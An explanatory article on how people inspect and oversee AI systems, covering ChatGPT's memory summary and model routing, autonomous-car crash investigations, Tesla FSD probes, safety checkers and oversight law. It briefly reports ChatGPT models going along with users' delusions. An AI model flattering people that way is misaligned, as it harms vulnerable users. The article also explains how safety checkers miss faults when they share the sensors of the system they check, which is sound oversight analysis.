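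The summary covered Willison's town, his fondness for pelicans and his work on databases. It also rated his recent messages, classing 25% of them as "good interaction quality". Willison thought the summary showed good taste, but he disliked having it in every conversation without his permission. He had also been testing whether ChatGPT could work out the location of a photograph, and the experiment was spoiled when he realised that it already had his home town from earlier chats.

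Chen and colleagues had to train probes to find out how a chatbot represented its user. In this case, the user model was already written in plain English and included in the input to every answer, so users lacked only a page where they could read it.

OpenAI added a page of this kind in June 2026, along with the third version of ChatGPT's memory. A background process, which the company calls "dreaming", reads many conversations and keeps updating one description of the user. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process later changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of facts. Users can read a summary, type in corrections or mark a detail "Don't mention this again".

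### What the summary leaves out

The new page shows only part of what ChatGPT may use. OpenAI warns on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not show individually. ChatGPT may also list sources below a reply, with links to the past chats, files or emails that contributed to it, but OpenAI warns that this list may not include every factor either.

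This makes the page better for finding mistakes than for ruling them out. A user can correct the summary if it names the wrong employer, but if it doesn't mention her insomnia, she can't conclude that ChatGPT won't use that information when she asks for advice about a new job.

Removing a fact takes more work than correcting one. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a detail but leaves the original source in place. To remove the detail completely, a user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, any chats that mention it (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Shaikh and colleagues' assistant had a similar weakness: it kept old descriptions of the user's screen.

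Where OpenAI offers the option, users can return to the older list by selecting "Saved memories" in the settings. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, the new memory is off unless an administrator makes it available. The reason is probably legal, since the agreement that covers patients' health information does not cover this feature, and OpenAI tells these customers not to enter such information when using it. The setting is therefore not evidence that OpenAI considers the written profile too hard to inspect.

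### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the memory on three abilities. For recall, a user might ask what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and a good answer had to fit the camera mentioned in an earlier chat. For following preferences, a vegetarian who asked for meal ideas had to get vegetarian ones. For staying current, the right answer depended on how much time had passed, so a user who had flown home from Singapore should not get a list of restaurants there.

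According to The Decoder, the success rate for recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 version of the memory to 67.9% with the 2025 version and 82.8% with the 2026 version. The success rate for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and the rate for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These large gains support the case for automatic updating. If the language models also improved between versions, some of the gain may come from that. The bigger limitation is that ChatGPT scores higher on all three tests for using what it has stored, so an assistant that put the user's home town into every picture could still do well. The tests also don't measure whether the summary page matches what the answers depend on, which a person needs to know before relying on the page to correct the system.

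### Complaints about the new memory

Some users had come to depend on the list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread Deltarune started on OpenAI's forum, one person described using saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" for rules such as when to ask a clarifying question and when to patch a draft instead of rewriting it. If a rule was wrong, they could find it and delete it. With the summary, they could no longer tell as clearly what the model had stored and what it was inferring. Another user worried that a detailed record of medicines and follow-up dates could shrink to a sentence about having insomnia and taking sleep medication.

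A forum staff member replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. That seems to conflict with the settings, where OpenAI labels the list "legacy" and has users choose between it and the new memory.

OpenAI's argument for the change is that people don't maintain lists. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company as saying that saved memories often went stale, depended on users to update them and could contradict each other. Its example was "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The point about upkeep is good, especially as most people had not written the items themselves. The example is less convincing, because both sentences can be true and anyone who saw them together would understand that the runner was injured. An automatic update might combine them correctly, or it might drop the marathon, and the runner would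 find out only if the change appeared in the summary.

Repeated rewriting can also lose information. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a 2026 experiment by Dylan Zhang in which GPT-5.4 solved 19 reasoning puzzles without any memory. The model then repeatedly condensed its experience of those puzzles into general lessons, with access to the correct solutions. Using these lessons, it solved only 54% of the same puzzles. Keeping the original records instead avoided nearly all of the loss.

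The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's memory is getting worse, because lessons about puzzles differ from facts about a person, and ChatGPT's recall scores went up. But it is a reason to keep the earlier version of a memory for comparison. Anthropic does this in Dreams, a tool for developers that writes a new memory and leaves the old one untouched. In ChatGPT, returning to the older list doesn't undo a profile update, because the list is a separate system.

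The forum posts show that the problem exists and describe in detail how it affects someone's work, but they can't show how common it is. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The few who posted in the thread relied on memory unusually heavily, and people who were happy with the summary had little reason to post.

Complaints can also understate a problem, because people report only what they notice. Willison noticed the memory because a sign appeared in a picture. If the same summary had made an answer slightly more technical, he might never have known. OpenAI could publish the share of users who switch back to the list. It already publishes some similar figures. Its *ChatGPT release notes* report that more than 70% of people who use its health feature let ChatGPT consult their connected health data without asking each time. But the share who switch back would still leave out anyone who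 didn't know about the setting or hadn't noticed a problem.

### Claude's visible searches

In 2025, Anthropic's assistant Claude began every conversation with no information about the user, according to Willison, who drew on an analysis by Shlok Khemani. When the user asked it to refer to earlier conversations, Claude called one of two search tools, and the user could see each call in the chat.

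When Claude searches earlier conversations, users can see what it looked up, but not how the result changed the reply. If no search appears, earlier conversations played no part in the answer. Users can't confirm this from ChatGPT's summary page. For something close to that assurance, they have to start a temporary chat without personalisation, and even then OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

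The difference between the two products was already shrinking. In September 2025, Anthropic announced an additional memory for its Team and Enterprise customers, a written summary that resembled OpenAI's. Users could view and edit the summary, and each project had a separate memory.

By March 2026, Anthropic also let people import memories from other assistants. Users paste a prompt into the other assistant, instructing it to list everything it has stored, without summarising or omitting anything, and then confirm that the list is complete. That confirmation is weak evidence because the same assistant produced the list. Claude had also gained a stored summary, so its search-only design of 2025 is a poor basis for comparing the two products in late 2026.

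### A separate part that users could not see

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models, some fast and cheap and others slower but better at reasoning. ChatGPT used a separate component, the router, to examine each request and pick a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the previous menu of models a "very confusing mess", and the router was meant to spare people the choice. At launch, OpenAI also removed the older models from ChatGPT without a transition period.

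This was a modular system by the definition used for cars and hearing aids. The router's output was the choice of a model, which OpenAI's engineers could record and check. But *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Information Age's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT-5 after user backlash* reports that Altman then admitted the router had broken. Someone who got a poor answer at the time couldn't tell whether GPT-5 was a poor model or the router had picked the wrong version of it.

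Experts had to guess too. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one request to different models, which could make an answer inconsistent. He could not confirm that it did this. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, pointed out that outsiders couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had also used a router.

When a system is split into parts, anyone with access to the connections between them can therefore inspect it. OpenAI got the engineering benefits, such as being able to upgrade one model without retraining the others. For users to benefit too, it would have had to show them which model the router chose, perhaps in a line under each reply.

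Without that information, some users suspected that the router was sending costly requests to cheap models, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports. Altman's figures suggest its overall effect was the opposite. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, he credits the router with raising the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures describe groups, so the router could still have given less reasoning to someone who had always picked the strongest model by hand.

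OpenAI soon gave users back some of their choices. It restored GPT-4o, a popular older model, for paying users within days, and it added a menu with the options "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back after feedback from "a subset" of its Plus and Pro users. Nobody outside the company knew how many users shared the complaints.

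### Switching models in sensitive conversations

In late September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of switching. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could answer an individual message with a different model that OpenAI considered better suited to the subject. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, explains that the change followed incidents in which ChatGPT models had gone along with users' delusions. OpenAI was also facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

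Paying users complained that ChatGPT had begun sometimes answering with a different model from the one they had selected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who wrote of "silent overrides" and called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the switching off. On OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user said that a question about politics inside an imaginary company had triggered a switch.

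Even a good detector will make unnecessary switches like that, because real crises are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in serious distress, and the detector catches 95% of those messages but also reacts to 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 messages, it would switch models about 21 times, and roughly 20 of those would be false alarms. OpenAI might reasonably accept that rate, since missing a crisis is much worse than giving someone an overcautious answer. The complaints therefore don't show that the detector was badly made. Some users may also have blamed it for replies it didn't affect, because they had no reliable way to check.

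Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). That helps only people who already suspect a switch. ChatGPT also routed each message separately, so the question could go to a different model from the one that wrote the puzzling reply.

OpenAI later began to label some of these replies. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), another forum thread, quotes OpenAI's explanation that users will "sometimes" see a note reading "Used GPT-5" under a reply. With this note, users can see at a glance which model wrote the reply as they read it. But if the note appears only sometimes, its absence does not prove that the selected model wrote the answer.

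### Who chooses the model in late 2026

OpenAI began to withdraw the original router in December 2025. Users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking". In a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI said the change was "to maximise choice". It also said that these users could "still" select reasoning, which suggests that they already had that choice.

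The Decoder, citing *Wired*, gives other reasons. OpenAI told *Wired* that these users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. These explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may well use the product less, but there is no public data to weigh them.

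Removing part of a system can also remove a protection that most users never knew they had. With the rollback, OpenAI stopped forwarding distressed users on these plans to a more careful model. It justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

Paying customers kept the automatic switching for longer. In August 2026, OpenAI made its fast and reasoning modes more alike in tone so that moving to a higher setting would not feel "like you're switching to a different mode", according to *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. This made the assistant more consistent, but it also removed a clue that users had relied on to notice a switch.

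On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching from the fast mode to reasoning for Plus and Pro users as well. They now set the thinking level themselves, and asking ChatGPT to "think harder" does not change it. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety on these plans, a decision that depends on judging the user's state of mind and is harder for users to make themselves.

Business customers still have a version of the old arrangement. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can add reasoning to an answer while the menu still shows "Instant", and the added reasoning may count against the customer's allowance. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this. An employee who doesn't know about the setting could use up the reasoning allowance without ever selecting reasoning.

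## Accident investigations, carmakers' designs and the rules on human oversight

Crash investigators can often get an automated car's logs, whereas ChatGPT users could only guess which model had answered them. In two well-documented crashes, investigators used the logged outputs of the cars' separate parts to find the step that went wrong. US regulators are now asking Tesla for similar records about driving software that is closer to end-to-end.

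### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs.

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The investigation's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how one part of the software labelled objects, largely from laser scanner data. Other parts predicted where the objects would go and planned the car's path.

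| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

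The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds and needs roughly 30 metres of hard braking to stop. But IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and there was none at that spot. The software also treated her as a new object each time the label changed, so it lost her earlier positions and could not work out that she was crossing the road.

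The planner therefore received a series of wrong predictions. According to *Blind Spot*, 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to swerve around an object labelled stationary, then dropped the plan when the label changed to a moving bicycle. At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and not to use emergency braking if that would only make an unavoidable crash less severe. If the car had immediately slowed by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit the woman at around 16 miles per hour instead of 39.

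The logs show a fault that testing each part separately might not have found. A labeller can make some mistakes if the next part keeps a record of where an object has been, but in Uber's design an ordinary labelling mistake also erased that record.

Nobody could have used these labels in real time to prevent the crash, because some lasted less than a second. The car's operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the footage, and it had removed the second operator from each car.

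Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which were independent of Uber's software, to switch off while that software was driving. After the crash, Uber made them available again.

If the car had used an end-to-end network, investigators would still have had the camera footage, the speed and the steering commands. They could have established from these that the car did not slow down. To find out why, someone would have had to run the network again on altered recordings, for instance with the bicycle removed. Uber's engineers could have done that, but an outside investigator would have needed the network and a good deal of help.

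### A wrong label after the impact

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent traced the second movement to the part of the system that classified collisions. Its technical review, which Cruise published in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that this part had recorded a side impact, after which the robotaxi was programmed to move out of traffic. A camera on the car's left side had a view of the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not keep tracking her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been a collision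 and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise had located the fault precisely enough to repair it, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to update the collision-detection software. The label "side impact" was readable and was the actual reason the car moved, but it described the collision incorrectly.

Good logs were also of little use to regulators until Cruise told them everything. Its first reports to the federal regulator did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its reporting and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report.

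### What regulators have asked Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the car. In early 2024, Tesla began giving customers a version in which a network trained end to end replaced most of the hand-written driving code. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, is investigating FSD's traffic violations and its behaviour in poor visibility.

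NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility in October 2024. Tesla had stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras. A separate system was meant to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

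Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the warning system the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

These crashes are weak evidence about end-to-end driving. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and the fatal crash happened in November 2023, before customers had the end-to-end version. The suspected defect is in the warning system, which has a defined job and could be tested separately. A modular car with only cameras could fail the same way if its warning system was poor.

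In March 2026, NHTSA turned the inquiry into an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA's questions became much more specific in July. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train two versions of the warning system, which thresholds those versions used, and how often they gave false alarms or missed a problem. It also asked for videos showing FSD's planned path before each crash, and everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

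Several questions concerned the driver. Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and NHTSA asked for the reasons and any safety tests. NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate, including a Tesla post claiming that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that claim has less reason to watch for the alert. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of them.

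### Red lights and the car's own display

The investigation into traffic violations raises the question of causal faithfulness more directly. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

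Some drivers complained that the car had failed to detect a traffic light correctly or had displayed the wrong colour. If the car ran a red light while displaying green, the display may have revealed the mistake that caused it, but if the display showed red, the driver saw a reassuring picture that did not control the car.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the information needed to tell these cases apart. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requests a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include how FSD classified the traffic light, whether that classification was accurate and matched the map, what FSD planned to do, and what it showed the driver. NHTSA also asked about any conflicts between what FSD indicates and what it plans.

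A modular system would normally pass most of these items from one part to the next. An end-to-end network may produce a traffic-light label as a side task, and Tesla could log that label to fill in the timeline. But the timeline would explain the violation only if the label was causally faithful. Tesla could test this by changing the light in the recorded video.

Finding the incidents was also slow. In NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla reported that it still had 8,313 records to review manually and could process about 300 a day. It expected to complete only 10 incidents a week once it had identified the relevant ones. NHTSA had already gathered 80 complaints and reports, which would take eight weeks at that rate if each described a different incident. This delay came from searching and reviewing records, so a modular design might not have avoided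 it.

Gaps in the records also limit what outsiders can learn. Tesla told NHTSA that its data and labels did not allow it to identify crashes involving FSD consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. When NHTSA separately audited crash reports that appeared to be late, Tesla said the delays were caused by a data collection fault that had since been fixed (NHTSA, 2025). Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged in federal filings in November, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. The Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading safety statistics.

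Investigators can still settle some questions from simple records, without access to a network's reasoning. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

### What the carmakers argue

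Tesla defends end-to-end driving by arguing that people cannot write down everything a good driver takes into account. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, made this argument in October 2025. One of his examples was a large puddle on a two-lane road. The car can drive through it or briefly use the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on the puddle, the view ahead and the traffic. Engineers would struggle to assign a fixed penalty to each option, but a network can learn the trade-off from human drivers.

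Elluswamy's second argument was that a modular system can lose information between perception and planning. A list of detected objects might give only the label "bird", a position and a speed, whether the birds are about to cross the road or intend to stay where they are. An end-to-end network can keep the cues that distinguish the two groups. He added that the network can still be trained to produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words.

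The argument about lost information holds when an interface leaves out something important, as Uber's did when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, but Uber could have fixed that by keeping them. The puddle example supports Tesla's case better, because it would be hard to add a field to the interface that captures good judgement.

Tesla also has a strong commercial reason to favour this design. Its customers' cars supply large amounts of driving video, and a system that needs only cameras can run on cars it has already sold. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation* reports that Elon Musk has said autonomous driving will largely determine the company's long-term value.

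Waymo, which runs robotaxis without anyone at the wheel, agrees with part of Tesla's argument. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes systems with a separate model for each small task as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo prefers fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant. But it rejects a single network from camera images to steering, because engineers would struggle to find out how the network made a decision. Waymo's independent validation layer checks every path that the main system proposes.

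Waymo cites its safety record in support of its design. The record reflects the whole service, including its laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and choice of where to operate, so it can't show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo's first two lessons are that several kinds of sensor are indispensable and that detailed maps are a powerful aid. In both, Waymo is defending expensive choices that Tesla, its main rival, has avoided.

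GM proposes a mixture of modular and end-to-end design that it calls "compound AI". *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shared network that turns sensor data into an internal representation. One part of the system decodes this into readable objects and maps. Another generates the car's path from the readable objects and the internal representation. Guardrails then check the path against physics, the drivable area and safety margins. GM trains the system end to end but can also train and test some parts separately.

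Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, argues that the readable outputs make the car's behaviour explainable to engineers and regulators. That is only partly true, because the path generator also receives the internal representation, so information can bypass the readable outputs. If an engineer deleted a cyclist from the object list, the car might still slow for the cyclist. That could make the car safer, but the list would then be a poor account of why the car slowed.

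GM wants to use this one system for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, so it has an interest in presenting the design as suitable for all of them. Agarwal gives no crash rates or controlled comparisons.

Nvidia, which sells computers and software to carmakers, runs two complete driving systems side by side. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the design for a Mercedes-Benz car in January 2026. He described an end-to-end model called Alpamayo, a conventional modular system and an evaluator that chooses between them. If the evaluator rates Alpamayo as very likely to handle the situation, Alpamayo drives. Otherwise, the simpler modular system takes over.

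This arrangement gives the car an alternative to stopping when the evaluator judges the learned model unreliable. Its weak point is that the evaluator has to recognise unfamiliar situations. If it failed to recognise a wall across the road, like the one in Fail2Drive, Alpamayo would stay in control. Running two systems also takes more computing power, so Nvidia has a commercial interest in the design because it sells the hardware.

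### How a checker works and what it misses

A checker receives a planned path, compares it with its own or a shared description of the surroundings, and either approves it or replaces it with something safer. For a stationary obstacle ahead, one simple rule is to approve the path only if

gap > v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is the car's speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the braking strength. At 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 39 metres. If a lorry has stopped 35 metres ahead, the checker rejects any path that continues towards it at that speed and orders braking.

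The calculation doesn't depend on how the network chose the path, so an engineer can check it without understanding the network. But it uses the gap to the lorry, so if dust hides the lorry from cameras that both the network and the checker rely on, the checker detects no lorry and approves the path.

Suppose the main network proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. One then gets through about once in a million hours. Now suppose that 30% of the dangerous paths result from objects that the shared sensors failed to detect. The checker misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 30.7% in total, so a dangerous path gets through about once in 33,000 hours. The figure of once in a million hours requires the kind of independence that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed.

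A separate sensor can reduce this problem. Waymo notes that radar can detect objects through rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera. Radar would help a checker most if the checker used its data directly. In GM's design, the readable objects available to the guardrails come from the same shared network that produces the path, so an error in that network can affect both.

A checker can also fail when it has the right objects but poor predictions of their movements. In Tempe, a rule that compared the planned path with the predicted positions would have approved the path for several seconds, because the software expected Herzberg to stand still or move along the next lane. A checker is also limited to the rules it has. Cruise's robotaxi would have passed a test for a clear road ahead before it pulled over, because the woman was already underneath it.

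A stricter checker would brake more often for harmless objects, which can cause rear-end crashes. Uber added its one-second delay to reduce such false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla to identify every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and to say whether those changes led FSD to miss more real hazards.

Waymo describes its validation layer both as a "hard backstop" and as an AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A learned judgement about whether another driver will give way is harder to inspect than a fixed limit on braking distance, and it needs the same careful testing as the network it checks. A checker can also hide a fault by repeatedly correcting it, as the emergency brakes did for the cyclist in Motional's road tests, so engineers need to log and investigate each intervention even when nobody is hurt.

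### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the act classes as high-risk, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and the setting in which it is used.

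Article 14 was due to apply to most such systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The article requires effective oversight but does not prescribe an architecture. A bank could use an end-to-end network for credit scoring if its staff could interpret the scores and overrule them. Intermediate outputs such as income and existing debt would make this easier, provided the score depended on them. Displaying them would not be enough if the staff still approved whatever the system suggested, as people sometimes did with the visible formula for apartment prices.

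Article 14 largely doesn't apply to cars, which the act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. But the European Commission has to take the act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The EU and many countries outside it approve cars under UN regulations, which also focus on results.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, in which the driver remains responsible. The system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and bring the car to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads until it asks the driver to take over. The system must wait at least 10 seconds after that request before it begins to stop the car, except in a severe failure or an emergency.

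Regulation 157 also requires a recorder that logs the time of events such as the system being switched on or off, a request to take over and an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use this log to establish whether the person or the system was driving. The regulation does not require a record of every object label, so a carmaker could comply without keeping the kind of evidence that explained the Tempe crash.

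The UN working group on automated vehicles approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026. It requires manufacturers to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. It also requires an audit of how they manage safety, along with tests and monitoring after release. A manufacturer can make a safety case for either a modular or an end-to-end system. Readable parts may make the case easier to write, but an approval authority still has to judge whether the evidence covers the conditions the car will encounter.

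The United States relies more on manufacturers' own certification and on investigations after release. When Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab on 3 September 2026, it certified that the car met all applicable federal standards. The car has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how Tesla had reached that conclusion, including whether it had treated some standards as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

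### Before release, on the road and after a crash

Overseers have the most time to check a car before its release. Modular designs help at this stage because an authority can test the object detector or the warning system separately and measure how well each works in fog. The authority must also test the whole car, since the parts of Uber's car failed because of how they worked together. It can do this for either design with a simulator that reacts to the car's movements.

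The authority also needs the independence and money to finish its checks. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla pressed the Dutch vehicle authority to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. The dispute, documented in emails Reuters obtained, was over how much checking Tesla would accept, and a more readable design would not have settled it.

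A driver has only seconds to react and needs a prompt, noticeable warning that the system can no longer handle the situation. A list of object labels would mostly distract them. An independent checker is more useful because it can act faster than a person, and because a Cybercab passenger has no brake pedal.

Logged intermediate outputs are most valuable after a crash, but they can also help with milder faults. NHTSA investigated Tesla's Summon feature, which lets owners move a parked car remotely, and closed the case in 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. Tesla had issued six updates to fix the feature. Although the company is committed to end-to-end driving, the last one added object detections from a separate neural network, according to Electrek.

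A petition now before NHTSA shows how such outputs would help investigators. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records an allegation, supported by three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. In a modular car, an investigator could look up the speed limit the planner had received. If it was the normal limit, the car had missed the school-zone sign or its active hours. If it was the lower limit, the planner had ignored it. With an end-to-end network, Tesla could alter the sign in the recorded video and run the network again, but NHTSA would have to rely on Tesla to run this test or obtain the means to do it itself.
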